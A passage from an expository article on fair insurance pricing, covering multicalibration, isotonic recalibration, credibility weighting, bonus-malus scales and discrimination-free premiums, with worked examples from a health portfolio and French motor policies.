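Balance correction produces the unawareness premium here, and multibalance correction produces the best-estimate premium. The match is exact because the original price revealed whether a customer smokes. If the original tariff had charged everyone the same price, multibalance correction would have produced the tariff of €227 and €160. The correction can use only the group and the information already in the price.

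Applying multibalance correction directly is also better than applying balance correction first. Suppose the same number of women and men pay €180, and that same number of each pay €220. At €180, the women cost €230 on average and the men €170. At €220, the women cost €210 and the men €190. Customers at both prices cost €200 on average, so balance correction moves everybody to €200. A later correction by sex can no longer separate customers by their original price, so it moves all women to €220 and all men to €180. Direct correction would have set the price for each of the four groups to that group's average cost.

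Neither correction can make the premium less accurate, as long as the insurer knows the true averages. Write b for the balance-corrected premium E[Y | π] and m for the multibalance-corrected premium E[Y | π, S]. The expected squared error of the original premium then splits into three parts:

E[(Y − π)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + E[(m − b)²] + E[(b − π)²]

Balance correction removes the last term, and splitting by group then removes the middle term. Neither term can be negative. In the table, the average squared distance from the best estimate starts at 785. Balance correction removes 140, and the split by sex removes the remaining 645.

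Denuit and colleagues prove the same ordering for a whole family of error measures, including those insurers use for claim counts. They contrast multicalibration with other fairness requirements, which generally make predictions worse. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues had a similar result for many overlapping groups. For any existing predictor, there is a multicalibrated one whose average squared error exceeds the original's by less than six times the permitted calibration error. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) adds that this requires a more complex model.

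The corrected price is more accurate because it may depend on S. Two customers with the same rating factors but different sexes now pay different amounts. An insurer cannot do this where the law bans pricing by sex. A later section discusses this conflict.

### Separate regressions for each group

Hardly any two customers pay exactly the same premium, so the insurer has to pool customers with similar premiums. Charpentier and colleagues average claims over a neighbourhood around each premium, which requires choosing the neighbourhood's width.

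Isotonic regression makes that choice from the data. It finds the corrected prices that best fit the claims without ever falling as the original premium rises. Suppose women at five rising premium levels, with equal exposure, had average claims of €100, €140, €120, €180 and €170. The third figure is lower than the second, so the method merges those two levels and sets both prices to €130. It merges the last two at €175 for the same reason and leaves the first at €100. Within each merged block, the price equals the average claims in the data. Repeating this separately for men gives an estimate of the multibalance-corrected premium.

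Wüthrich and Ziegel (2023), in *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio*, recommend this method for insurance because it has no settings to tune. They prove, for a simple model of random noise, that noisier data lead to fewer price levels on average. In one simulated example with 100 observations, the method produced 46 levels, but only 13 when they multiplied the noise by ten. Insurance claims are very noisy, so the corrected tariff tends to be coarse, which makes it easier to explain.

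The method works well only if the original premium ranks customers correctly by expected cost, which the health tariff does not do for women and men together. Fitting a separate regression for each sex makes this assumption easier to satisfy, because the ranking then has to be correct only within each sex, and smokers cost more than non-smokers among both women and men.

It also leaves each regression with less data. A small group's corrected prices may jump sharply from one block to the next, and prices are guaranteed to match claims only on the policies used in the regression. Charpentier and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that a second modelling step on the same data as the first can overfit. An insurer should therefore set some policies aside for the correction, which leaves fewer for the original model.

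### Correcting the premium in small steps

The second method in Denuit and colleagues repeats the check for conditional bias and corrects a little each time:

1. Sort the policies into bands by current premium and estimate each group's conditional bias in each band.
2. Where a group has little exposure, pull its estimate towards the average for the whole band. The next section explains how.
3. Add a fraction η of the result, the step size, to the premiums of that group in that band.
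4. Form new bands from the new premiums and repeat, until the largest correction is smaller than a tolerance δ, expressed as a share of the average premium in its cell.

For example, smoking men in the health portfolio pay €229 under the unawareness premium, which is €63 too much. With a step size of 0.2 and no pulling towards the band average, the first round lowers their price by €12.5 and leaves a gap of €50. Each further round removes a fifth of the remaining gap. With a tolerance of 1%, the procedure stops after nine rounds, when smoking men pay €175 and still overpay by €8.

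The tolerance δ applies to the next adjustment, not to the remaining gap. With η = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, the procedure can therefore stop while a group's estimated bias is still up to δ/η, or 5%, of its premium. A small group's own gap can be even larger if the second step has pulled its estimate towards the band average.

The insurer has to repeat the corrections because they move customers into different bands. Someone whose premium rises from €176 to €190 joins other customers who pay about €190, and the average claims of this new mix may no longer match the premium. If the insurer kept the original bands and made one full correction, it would get a rough version of multibalance correction.

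The procedure cannot go round in circles, at least in the simple case where each round corrects one cell. If a cell contains a share q of the exposure and has a bias of b, adding ηb to its premiums lowers the average squared error on the data by

q · b² · η(2 − η)

With a step size of 0.2, each correction removes 36% of the error that a full correction would remove. Because the error cannot fall below zero, the number of sizeable corrections is limited.

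Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, study a general family of such procedures. They prove that, under certain conditions, the error above that of the best premium the permitted corrections can reach shrinks at least in proportion to 1 divided by the number of rounds. But they also find that, in practice, late rounds start to fit chance patterns in the claims, so stopping early matters.

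### When the sensitive variable is a number

Age and income have no natural groups, and cutting them into bands hides differences within each band. Denuit and colleagues therefore use smooth averages instead. To correct a €300 premium for a six-year-old car, they average the claims of policies with similar premiums and cars of a similar age, giving the most weight to the closest matches.

Write m(p, s) for this average at premium p and age s, and m₀(p) for the average that uses the premium only. The difference, δ(p, s) = m(p, s) − m₀(p), is how much more a car of age s costs than others at the same premium. (This δ is unrelated to the tolerance above.) The corrected premium is

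m₀(π) + δ(π, S) − E[δ(π, S) | π]

The last term corrects the differences so that they average to zero at each premium. They should roughly do so already, since some cars cost more than the others and some less, but they may not do so exactly because the two averages use different neighbourhoods. If the differences average +€4 at €300, the formula takes €4 off every price there, so that total income at that premium still matches claims.

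An iterative version re-estimates both averages in each round and takes small steps. Both versions work poorly where few policies have a similar premium and car age, for example very old cars with very high premiums.

### The French motor policies

Denuit and colleagues tried these methods on the 677,991 French motor policies, with vehicle age as S. They fitted a Poisson model with smooth effects to 60% of the policies, and used 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Both iterative procedures used a step size of 0.2 and a tolerance of 0.01. For the first test, they split vehicle age into three roughly equal groups (up to 3 years, 3 to 9, and over 9) and the premiums into ten bands. For the second, they treated vehicle age as continuous.

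Autocalibration corrected the original premium, which was much too low for the most expensive customers. Multicalibration also brought the remaining gaps for the three age groups close to zero in every band.

The table below gives the accuracy on the test policies. Deviance measures prediction error for claim counts, and lower is better. The Gini coefficient measures how strongly the premiums separate customers who are cheap to insure from those who are expensive to insure, and higher is better.

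| | Deviance, three age groups | Gini | Deviance, continuous age | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original premium | 36,310.68 | 0.5783 | 36,310.68 | 0.5783 |
| Autocalibration, iterative | 33,882.79 | 0.7237 | 33,793.14 | 0.6941 |
| Balance correction, one step | 33,912.20 | 0.7221 | 33,799.32 | 0.6973 |
| Multicalibration, iterative | 33,779.73 | 0.6876 | 33,781.86 | 0.6904 |
| Multibalance correction, one step | 33,808.72 | 0.6938 | 33,814.61 | 0.7023 |

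Almost all the improvement came from autocalibration, before the procedure used vehicle age. With three age groups, autocalibration lowered the deviance by 2,428 and multicalibration lowered it by another 103, about 4% of the total gain. With continuous age, multicalibration lowered it by only 11, less than half a percent of the total gain.

Even the improvement of 103 may have little to do with the groups. Autocalibration ignores vehicle age, so its result should be the same in both tests, but it differs by 90 because one version averages claims in ten bands and the other uses smooth regression. Changing how claims are averaged therefore improved the premium nearly as much as splitting it by vehicle age did.

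With continuous age, multibalance correction did worse than autocalibration alone (33,814.61 against 33,793.14) and also worse than its direct counterpart, balance correction. This could not happen if the insurer knew the true averages, as the theory assumes. But the insurer has to estimate them, and a surface over premium and age is harder to estimate than a line over premium. The iterative procedure, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the band average, avoided this drop in performance.

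The Gini coefficients do not follow the theory well either. A multicalibrated premium should separate customers at least as strongly as an autocalibrated one, because autocalibration averages groups together, which narrows price differences. Yet the coefficient fell from 0.7237 to 0.6876. It fell in three of the four comparisons and rose only for the one-step method with continuous age. Estimation error is again a likely reason. The large initial rise, from 0.5783 to over 0.72, probably occurred because the corrections widened price differences that had been too narrow, not because the ranking improved. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two premiums, and it produced nearly the same rise.

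The study shows that multicalibration is feasible on a real portfolio, but it provides only weak evidence about protected groups. Vehicle age is not a protected characteristic, and each of its three groups had about 45,000 test policies, far more than many minority groups would have. The results also come from a single random split of the data and have no margin of error, so a difference of 11 or 20 in deviance may be due to chance.

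It is also unclear what the correction had to fix, because the paper makes conflicting statements about whether vehicle age was a rating factor. The paper reports the same original model in both tests, with identical deviance and Gini coefficient, so one of the statements must be wrong. If vehicle age was in the model, multicalibration only corrected a poor fit. If it was not, the small gain suggests that vehicle age adds little to the prediction once the premium is right.

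### When does the correction help?

Experiments outside insurance also suggest that the starting model matters a great deal. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran two families of multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on five tabular datasets, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each. One of the datasets is an American survey of medical spending, in which the models predict medical visits. The figures below show the calibration error of the worst-off group, which is roughly the average gap between predicted and actual probability:

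| Starting model | No correction | Isotonic regression, ignoring groups | Hébert-Johnson algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |

The neural network and the random forest were already well calibrated, and the group-based correction made them slightly worse. It helped the decision tree and naive Bayes, a crude model that tends to give extreme probabilities. For naive Bayes, ordinary isotonic regression achieved most of the same improvement without knowing anyone's group, much like autocalibration in the French study. (The last column is the same for every model, presumably because the best version of the algorithm used all the data for the correction and none for the model.)

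Hansen, Devic and colleagues also found that setting data aside for correction can reduce a model's accuracy. On a set of mortgage applications, a neural network performed best for its worst-off group when 40% of the training data went to correction, but its overall accuracy was highest, by about 2 percentage points, when only 10% did. Using the same data for training and correction worked about as well on the mortgage data but clearly harmed results on a set of credit card customers.

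In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) argue that companies do not face such a trade-off. Their method, which Meta uses in hundreds of its models, fits boosted trees to the outcomes with the current prediction as an extra input, then repeats this with the improved prediction. It stops when the error on separate validation data rises. On 11 public datasets, it reduced their measure of multicalibration error by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the Hébert-Johnson algorithm. It also improved accuracy. In live tests at Meta, it beat a simple recalibration method on 24 of 27 models.

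The two studies conflict less than this suggests. On the medical survey, which has only 11,000 people, both found little to gain: Tax and colleagues reduced the error by just 3%. Their largest reduction, 93%, came on a dataset of 3.2 million people, while the largest tabular dataset in the earlier study had about 200,000. Their measure reflects both the size of the miscalibration and the strength of the evidence for it, which leaves more room for improvement on large datasets. Their public tests also started from logistic regression, a simple model that boosted trees can often improve for reasons unrelated to groups. That last explanation does not apply to the live tests, where the existing models were already boosted trees.

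Repetition mattered. When Tax and colleagues allowed only one round, multicalibration error more than doubled on 6 of the 11 datasets. This agrees with the French results, where the iterative method had the lower deviance both times.

Even a model that fits well overall needs to be checked for bias within each group. In a simulation, Ye and Li found that a random forest often predicted better than a linear model but could still be more biased against particular groups. The linear model did well on groups when it included them as variables, for the same reason as the Poisson models described earlier. Its advantage shrank when they left the group variables out, as an insurer must do if it may not price by S.

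An insurer could copy the safeguard in Meta's method and keep a correction only if it lowers the error on policies set aside for testing. This check should catch changes like the one-step correction for continuous vehicle age. The rest of the method does not yet fully apply to insurance pricing because it handles only yes/no outcomes. Tax and colleagues also warn that it can make predictions worse if the population changes after training.

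## What does credibility weighting do for small groups?

Any correction for bias starts with measuring the bias, and in a small group that measurement depends mostly on chance. The €63 that smoking men in the health portfolio appear to overpay is based on only four claims, and a fifth would have cut it to €21. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points to evidence that estimates for minority subgroups can be extremely noisy even in large datasets, and that ignoring the noise leads to both false alarms and missed harms.

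An insurer that relies entirely on the four claims charges these men €167, and one that ignores the claims charges €229. Credibility weighting is the standard actuarial method for choosing a price in between.

### The Bühlmann–Straub formula

Credibility theory estimates a group's cost as a weighted average of its own experience and the experience of everybody:

estimate = z · (group's own average) + (1 − z) · (overall average)

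The credibility weight z is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with exposure. In the Bühlmann–Straub model, which extends one that Bühlmann published in 1967, it is

z = w / (w + c), with c = within-group variance / between-group variance

Here w is the group's exposure. The within-group variance measures how much claims in a single policy-year vary around the group's true average, and the between-group variance measures how much the true averages differ between groups. Noisy claims raise c and lower the weight. Large differences between the true averages do the opposite, because the overall average is then a poor guide to any one group.

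The formula comes from minimising the expected squared error. If s² is the variance within groups and t² the variance between them, the error of the weighted average is

z² · s²/w + (1 − z)² · t²

The first term is the error from noise in the group's own average, and the second is the error from treating the group as typical. Their sum is smallest at z = w / (w + s²/t²).

An exercise in the open actuarial textbook chapter *Chapter 12 Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* describes a company with 13 claims in 36 vehicle-years, or 0.36 claims per vehicle per year. The average across all such companies is 0.5. The exercise assumes a within-group variance of 0.5 and a between-group variance of 0.05, so their ratio, c, is 10 and the credibility weight, z, is 36/(36 + 10), or 0.78. The resulting estimate is 0.39 claims per vehicle per year, fairly close to the company's own record.

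Insurers can use the same idea for rating factors with many levels, such as car model, where most levels have few policies. Ohlsson, in a Stockholm University report, combines credibility with the usual regression model, so that a rare model starts from the price its other characteristics suggest and moves away from it only as far as its claims justify. (Ohlsson also thinks that insurers use credibility less than it deserves.)

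### Shrinking a group's bias towards its premium band

Denuit and colleagues apply the weight to biases instead of costs. Write b for the measured bias of one group in one premium band, and B for the bias of the whole band. Their iterative procedure corrects the group's premiums using

z · b + (1 − z) · B, with z = w / (w + c)

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls the group's figure towards the band's. A large group receives nearly its full correction, while a tiny group receives a correction close to the one for the whole band.

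The table shows one pass through the health portfolio, starting from the unawareness premium, with c set to an illustrative 100 policy-years and the whole correction applied at once. The band bias B starts at zero because the unawareness premium is autocalibrated.

| | Exposure | Measured bias | Weight z | Correction | New premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women who smoke | 133 | +€11 | 0.57 | +€6 | €236 |
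| Men who smoke | 24 | −€63 | 0.19 | −€12 | €217 |
| Women who do not smoke | 131 | +€38 | 0.57 | +€21 | €197 |
| Men who do not smoke | 301 | −€16 | 0.75 | −€12 | €164 |

Smoking men have by far the largest measured bias, but they get only 19% of the correction it calls for.

The pass also upsets the balance within each band. Smokers now pay €567 more in total than their claims cost, and non-smokers pay €909 less. Before the pass, the women's and men's total gaps in each band cancelled out. The larger group has the higher weight, so its total premium changes by more than the other group's. Women are the larger group among smokers, and their premiums rise, while men are the larger group among non-smokers, and their premiums fall. The next pass has to correct this imbalance as well as the groups' remaining gaps.

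Denuit and colleagues warn that the formula's likeness to credibility theory is "algebraic rather than structural". In the Bühlmann–Straub model, each group has a hidden risk level that persists from year to year, and its claims are repeated measurements of that level. A premium band has no such persistent level, because its bias changes when the insurer changes the premium. Without an underlying random-effects model, w/(w + c) may not be the best possible weight. Denuit and colleagues therefore treat the formula as a way to stabilise the corrections, and c as a tuning parameter.

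### Why repeated passes undo the shrinkage

A second full pass with the same two bands, smokers and non-smokers, lowers the price for smoking men from €217 to €204. After ten passes they pay €170, which is within €4 of their measured cost, so the shrinkage has almost disappeared.

This follows from the published formula. Suppose the procedure has come to rest, so that the correction is zero for every group in a band:

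z · b + (1 − z) · B = 0

Since (1 − z)/z equals c/w, each group's bias must be b = −(c/w) · B, or w · b = −c · B. Now add this up over the groups in the band. If there are L groups with total exposure W, the left side is the band's total bias, W · B, so

W · B = −L · c · B

W, L and c are all positive, so this can hold only if B is zero, and then every b is zero too. With fixed bands, the only resting point therefore has no measured bias in any cell, whatever value of c the insurer chose. Repeated passes reach that point for any step size up to 1, so shrinkage affects the final premium only because the procedure stops early.

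The actual procedure forms new bands after each pass, but the algebra still applies to the bands in force when the corrections reach zero. The value of c affects the intermediate passes, including who shares a band, so two values of c could lead to different tariffs that are both free of measured bias.

The argument also holds only if c is finite. Denuit and colleagues obtain their autocalibrated premium by making c so large that z is practically zero and the procedure corrects only the bands. With a large but finite c, the procedure would eventually correct the groups too, though it might take thousands of passes.

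### How much bias may remain

Even without shrinkage, the stopping rule lets a cell keep a bias of up to δ/η of its premium, where δ is the tolerance and η the step size. Shrinkage reduces the next correction in a band that is balanced overall to η · z · b, so the limit rises to

δ / (η · z)

With the settings that Denuit and colleagues chose, that is 5%/z. With c at 100, the limits are:

| Exposure of the cell, in policy-years | Weight z | Bias that may remain |
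|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.90 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 25 | 0.20 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 55% |

The smallest groups can keep the most bias. In the health portfolio, these settings stop the procedure after eight passes. Smoking men then pay €211, which is still €44 more than their measured claims. Without shrinkage, the same procedure leaves them overpaying by €8. Non-smoking women underpay by €14, and the other two groups pay within about €5 of their cost.

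Some of the €44 is probably luck, because the €63 it comes from has a standard deviation of €90. That is the case for leaving it, and it would be wrong to count the whole amount as unfairness. *Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026), a review of these methods in economics, explains that shrinkage makes a large set of estimates more accurate overall but understates the true outliers. Smoking men are such an outlier if they really cost €63 less than they pay.

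We should also expect small groups to be outliers here. The basic version of the method in Hull and Kolesár assumes that a unit's true value is unrelated to how precisely it can be measured. They note that this fails if, for example, better schools attract more pupils. It also fails in a balanced premium band with two groups, where the minority always has the larger bias per policy-year. Among smokers, the men's bias is 5.5 times the women's. The formula therefore shrinks estimates most for the groups whose true bias should be largest.

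Allowing more error in small groups is reasonable, but the allowance could grow more slowly as groups shrink. In their definition of multicalibration, Tax and colleagues scale the permitted error by the noise expected in each group. Their rule permits twice the average error in a group a quarter of the size. For groups much smaller than c, the stopping rule above permits nearly four times the bias when the group is a quarter of the size.

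Shrinkage is also unsuitable for an audit. Hull and Kolesár advise against it when the question concerns one particular unit rather than a large set of decisions. An insurer setting hundreds of cell prices has good reason to shrink its estimates. A regulator checking whether one minority overpays should look at the unshrunk estimate of that group's bias, with its margin of error, because a shrunken estimate will look reassuring whenever the group is small enough.

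### Choosing c

Denuit and colleagues do not report which c they used for the French policies. The textbook chapter allows for judgement in setting it. A larger c makes prices more stable but less responsive to a group's experience.

An insurer can check that judgement by working out how much variation between groups a given c implies. If claim counts follow a Poisson distribution, their variance within a group equals the claim frequency, which is 0.19 in the health portfolio. Dividing this by a c of 100 gives a between-group variance of 0.0019, or a standard deviation of 0.044. An insurer that chooses 100 is therefore assuming that groups in the same band typically differ from the band's average by about €44. One that expects differences of about €20 would need a c of 475, which would give smoking men a weight of 0.05. Uneven claim sizes raise the c needed for a given difference. If they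 vary as much as in the workers' compensation data, a typical difference of €44 requires a c of 1,700.

The insurer can also try to estimate the between-group variance from its data. It measures how much the groups' averages differ and subtracts the part expected from noise. This gives a c of about 350 for the non-smokers. For the smokers it gives a negative variance, because women's and men's averages differ by less than expected from noise alone. The textbook chapter warns that this can happen and that the method then fails.

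Two groups are too few to estimate how much groups differ in general. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) compared ways of estimating a model's performance in small subgroups. Shrinkage with its strength estimated from the data was more precise than using each subgroup's own average, and it beat a regression-based method when there were enough subgroups. An insurer with five ethnic groups and ten bands has 50 cells to estimate from, but with two sexes and ten bands it has only 20.

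An older approach, limited fluctuation credibility, does not use the between-group variance. It sets a number of claims at which a group's own experience gets full weight. For an observed count to fall within 5% of its expected value 95% of the time, a group needs (1.96/0.05)² claims, or about 1,537. For a group with fewer claims, the weight is the square root of its claim count divided by 1,537. Smoking men, with four claims, would get 0.05, and even non-smoking men would get only 0.18.

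For a large insurer, the most practical method is probably to try several values of c and keep the one that predicts best on policies set aside for testing, much as Tax and colleagues choose their number of rounds. The insurer should choose c and the number of passes together, because more passes undo a larger c. It should also check the error within each group. Smoking men make up 4% of the health portfolio's exposure, so a c that suits everyone else could give the lowest overall error and still be wrong for them.

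The insurer also has to decide what to shrink towards. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) includes methods that pull estimates towards a constant and methods that pull them towards a fitted model. Denuit and colleagues shrink towards the band's bias, so the estimate for men who smoke is pulled towards that of a band that is 85% women. The insurer could instead shrink towards the bias for all men, who overpay by €20 across the whole portfolio. That would lower the price for men who smoke to €201 in one pass instead of €217. This would matter most for a minority that overpays a little in every band, when there is too little data to establish the bias in any one cell but enough to establish it for the whole group.

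### What a policyholder's own claims reveal

Credibility weighting also applies to single customers. Experience rating adjusts a premium to the policyholder's own claims record. In car insurance, it usually takes the form of a bonus-malus system, a scale of discounts for claim-free years and surcharges for claims. Factors left out of the tariff, including banned variables, still affect how often someone claims. Pitrebois, Denuit and Walhin (2003), in *Setting a Bonus-Malus Scale in the Presence of Other Rating Factors*, give quick reflexes and aggressive driving as examples of hidden factors that claims reveal over time.

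They multiply the ordinary premium by

(a + actual claims) / (a + expected claims)

where a is smaller when drivers with the same rating factors differ more. They estimated a at 2.14 from 158,061 Belgian car policies. An average driver there had 0.1125 claims a year, so ten years without a claim earn a discount of 34%, while two claims in ten years bring a surcharge of 27%.

Credibility weighting uses z = expected claims / (expected claims + a) and, on average, closes a share z of whatever gap the tariff left. In the Belgian data, women had about 7% more claims than men with otherwise identical characteristics. If an insurer dropped sex from that tariff, ten years of claims would close roughly a third of the gap without anyone recording the driver's sex. The gap closes faster when claims are more frequent. With the same a, the average overpayment by smoking men in the health portfolio would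 fall from €63 to €30 in ten years.

That is only an average. If claim counts follow a Poisson distribution, about 23% of these men would have three or more claims in ten years through bad luck. They would then pay at least €266, which is more than they paid at the start. New customers have no claims record, so they get no correction.

Most insurers use a simple scale in place of the formula. On one scale that Pitrebois and colleagues studied, each claim-free year moves a driver down one of six levels, and any claim sends the driver back to the top. Without other rating factors, premiums should range from 71% of the base price at the bottom to 167% at the top. With the Belgian rating factors in the tariff, the range narrows to between 81% and 143%. The study extends an earlier paper also called *Setting a Bonus-Malus Scale in the Presence of Other Rating Factors*, in which Taylor (1997) argued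 that good drivers need a smaller bonus if their base premium already rewards them. By the same logic, an insurer that loses a strong rating factor should widen its scale.

A uniform scale can also charge people twice for the same risk. Drivers in a high-risk class pay a high base premium because they are expected to have more claims, and then pay a surcharge when they have them. In the Belgian portfolio, drivers at the top of the scale had an expected claim frequency of 12.8% based on their rating factors alone, against 10.6% at the bottom. *Double-Counting Problem of the Bonus-Malus System* (2019) traces the problem to characteristics such as age and gender, which affect both the base premium and the claims record. A proxy can have the same effect. If the smoking surcharge already covers part of women's higher costs, a uniform scale would charge smoking women for those costs again. The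 formula avoids this by comparing each person's claims with the number their own premium implies.

Despite these flaws, past claims are often the best single predictor of future ones, according to the textbook chapter *Chapter 12 Bonus-Malus*. France requires car insurers to use a bonus-malus system, whereas American law often limits experience rating, as *The Cost of Legal Restrictions on Experience Rating* describes. The French policies that Denuit and colleagues studied already included each driver's bonus-malus level among the rating factors. The price therefore already reflected part of the effect of any omitted variable, which may be one reason correcting for vehicle age improved the predictions so little.

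## What can an insurer do when the law forbids using the group?

Multicalibration corrects the mispricing of women and men by setting different prices for them, and credibility weighting only makes the difference smaller. An insurer can use neither method where the law bans pricing by sex. Denuit and colleagues prove that the conflict between correcting the mispricing and obeying the ban is almost unavoidable, so an insurer under a ban needs a weaker goal.

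### Why a price that ignores sex cannot be multicalibrated

Suppose a premium π depends only on the permitted factors X and is also multicalibrated, so that E[Y | π, S] = π. The right-hand side doesn't depend on S, so the left-hand side can't either. Women and men who pay the same premium must therefore have the same average claims:

E[Y | π, S] = E[Y | π]

If they don't, no correction can make the premium multicalibrated without using sex. Multibalance correction, which replaces each premium with the average claims of the customer's group at that premium, changes the smokers' premium from €229 to €241 for women and €167 for men. The new tariff is multicalibrated, but it sets premiums by sex, which the law forbids.

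No other tariff for the health portfolio does better. An insurer that ignores sex can either charge smokers and non-smokers different prices or charge everyone the same. In both cases, women cost the insurer more than men who pay the same price.

The exception is a portfolio in which sex does not help predict cost once the premium is known, which can happen by accident. Suppose women cost €220 and men €180 in the city, the figures are reversed in the country, and all four groups are the same size. Everybody pays €200, and both sexes cost €200 on average. The tariff is multicalibrated with respect to sex, although it misprices every customer by €20.

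Denuit and colleagues conclude that multicalibration is not relevant in practice for a variable that the insurer may not use. They intend the method for sensitive variables that are still legal to use, such as disability or health status. For insurers that want to respect "the spirit of the anti-discrimination law" on sex, they suggest using a permitted factor strongly correlated with sex as the sensitive variable, S. They also mention that S could be a prediction of the customer's sex from the rating factors.

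Neither substitute would help much. The unawareness premium E[Y | X] is already multicalibrated with respect to anything an insurer can calculate from X, by the same one-line proof as for the best-estimate premium. If the health insurer calibrates on smoking, its premiums are still €229 and €176. Calibrating on a proxy can correct a badly fitted model, but it cannot close the gap between women and men who have the same rating factors.

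An insurer could match each sex's total premiums to its total claims without asking anyone's sex. In the health portfolio, it would do this by charging smokers €305 and non-smokers €148. But this makes smoking a much stronger proxy for sex, raising the surcharge for smokers from €53 to €156, and a smoking man would overpay by €138.

### The discrimination-free premium

If the mispricing has to stay, an insurer can at least remove the proxying. Lindholm and colleagues propose the discrimination-free premium:

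h(X) = Σ E[Y | X, S = s] · P*(S = s)

The insurer first fits a model that includes sex. It then estimates what each customer would cost as a woman and as a man, and averages the two using weights P* that are the same for everyone. The unawareness premium is also an average of these two costs, but its weights P(S = s | X) change with the customer's rating factors. With fixed weights, smoking no longer affects the price through its correlation with sex.

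The obvious weights are the groups' shares of the portfolio, which are 44.8% for women and 55.2% for men:

- smokers: 0.2406 × 0.448 + 0.1667 × 0.552 = 0.200
- non-smokers: 0.2137 × 0.448 + 0.1595 × 0.552 = 0.184

The smoking surcharge falls from €53 to €16. However, these prices bring in enough for only 110.77 claims, and the portfolio had 112. Lindholm and colleagues describe three ways to make up the difference:

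| Correction | Smokers pay | Non-smokers pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | €199.8 | €183.8 |
| Add the same amount to every premium | €201.9 | €185.9 |
| Raise every premium by the same percentage | €202.0 | €185.8 |
| Raise the weight for women to 48.3% | €202.4 | €185.7 |

It hardly matters here which one the insurer picks, because the shortfall was only 0.2% in Lindholm and colleagues' simulated portfolio of 100,000 health policies. If the effect of sex is additive, meaning that the difference in expected claims between men and women is the same whatever their other rating factors, there is no shortfall.

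With three or more groups, many sets of weights make total premiums equal total expected costs. Lindholm and colleagues choose the set closest to the groups' actual shares. When the uncorrected prices are too low, this tends to raise premiums most for customers whose cost depends most on their group. The same thing happens in the last row of the table, where smokers pay €2.6 extra and non-smokers €1.9, because sex affects smokers' costs more.

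An insurer could also give women a weight of 100% and charge everyone as if they were women, €241 for smokers and €214 for non-smokers. These prices also avoid proxying, but the insurer would collect 16% more than the claims cost.

### Removing the proxying widens the mispricing

Women cause 53.6% of the health portfolio's costs. They pay 47.8% of the total under the unawareness premium and only 45.7% under the discrimination-free premium (45.8% after the weights are rebalanced). The following table shows claims minus premium per policy-year, with the rebalanced prices of €202 and €186 in the last column:

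| | Unawareness premium | Discrimination-free premium |
|---|---|---|
| Women who smoke | +€11 | +€38 |
| Men who smoke | −€63 | −€36 |
| Women who do not smoke | +€38 | +€28 |
| Men who do not smoke | −€16 | −€26 |
| All women | +€24 | +€33 |
| All men | −€20 | −€27 |
| All smokers | €0 | +€27 |
| All non-smokers | €0 | −€10 |

Some people gain, including smoking men, who had the largest overpayment and see it fall from €63 to €36. But the average gap grows for both sexes, and the typical distance from the best-estimate premium rises from €25 to €30.

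Another drawback, shown in the last two rows, is that the tariff is no longer autocalibrated. Smokers pay €27 less than they cost, and non-smokers make up for it by paying €10 too much. A competitor that keeps the unawareness premium can offer non-smokers €176 instead of €186 and leave the first insurer with the smokers. An insurer that removes proxying on its own therefore takes a risk that it wouldn't face if every insurer had to do the same.

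The wider gap between the sexes is no accident of these numbers. Suppose the effect of sex is additive, so that a woman costs c more than a man with the same rating factors. Women then underpay on average by

- c · (1 − average of P(woman | X) among women) under the unawareness premium
- c · (1 − P(woman)) under the discrimination-free premium

The average of P(woman | X) among women is at least P(woman), because women are by definition most common at the values of X where the share of women is high. More exactly, it equals

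P(woman) + Var(P(woman | X)) / P(woman)

and a variance cannot be negative. The two averages are equal only if X says nothing about sex. In the health portfolio, P(woman | X) averages 58% among women, compared with 45% for the whole portfolio. With a c of about €58, the underpayment comes to €24 under the unawareness premium and €32 under the discrimination-free premium, close to the figures in the table.

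The effect of sex doesn't have to be additive for this to hold. Write Δ(X) again for the extra cost of a woman over a man with the same rating factors, and suppose the insurer rebalances by adding the same amount to every premium. Moving from the unawareness premium to the discrimination-free premium then lowers women's average premium by

E[Δ(X) · (P(woman | X) − P(woman))²] / P(woman)

This cannot be negative if women cost at least as much as men at every value of X. In the health portfolio, it is €9.

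With three or more groups, a single group can come out ahead. Take three groups of equal size, A, B and C, that cost €170, €200 and €230. The only rating factor has no effect of its own on claims, but separates A from the other two:

| | Cost | Unawareness premium | Discrimination-free premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €170 | €170 | €200 |
| B | €200 | €215 | €200 |
| C | €230 | €215 | €200 |

Group B overpays by €15 under the unawareness premium because it shares a rating class with C. The discrimination-free premium removes that overpayment, but A then overpays by €30 and C underpays by €30. When the group effect is additive, switching to the discrimination-free premium can never reduce the average squared gap across groups, weighted by their size, and here the switch raises it from 150 to 600.

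### The causal reading

The unawareness price for smokers is the average cost of the people who smoke. The discrimination-free price, weighted by the portfolio's shares of women and men, can be read as the average cost if everybody in the portfolio smoked. In causal inference, the notation for this is E[Y | do(X = x)], where "do" means that someone sets X to x instead of observing who has that value. If everybody smoked, 45% of smokers would be women, the same share as in the portfolio, so an insurer could not infer anyone's sex from smoking.

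Lindholm and colleagues prove the equivalence for a simple causal structure in which sex may influence smoking and both may influence claims, but nothing else influences both smoking and claims. If this structure holds, the €16 surcharge is the average effect of smoking on claims.

The assumption is strong. If stressful jobs lead people to smoke and also make them ill, part of the €16 surcharge reflects the effect of the job. The price would still be free of proxying for sex, since the definition of the discrimination-free premium needs no causal assumptions, but the surcharge would not be the cost of smoking alone. Using the rebalanced weight of 48.3% also rules out a causal interpretation, because it is no longer the real share of women.

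Lindholm and colleagues find the assumptions reasonable for insurance. But a directly sold motor policy typically has more than 50 rating variables, and they consider a causal diagram of that size hard to build and check.

### Thin data and poor models

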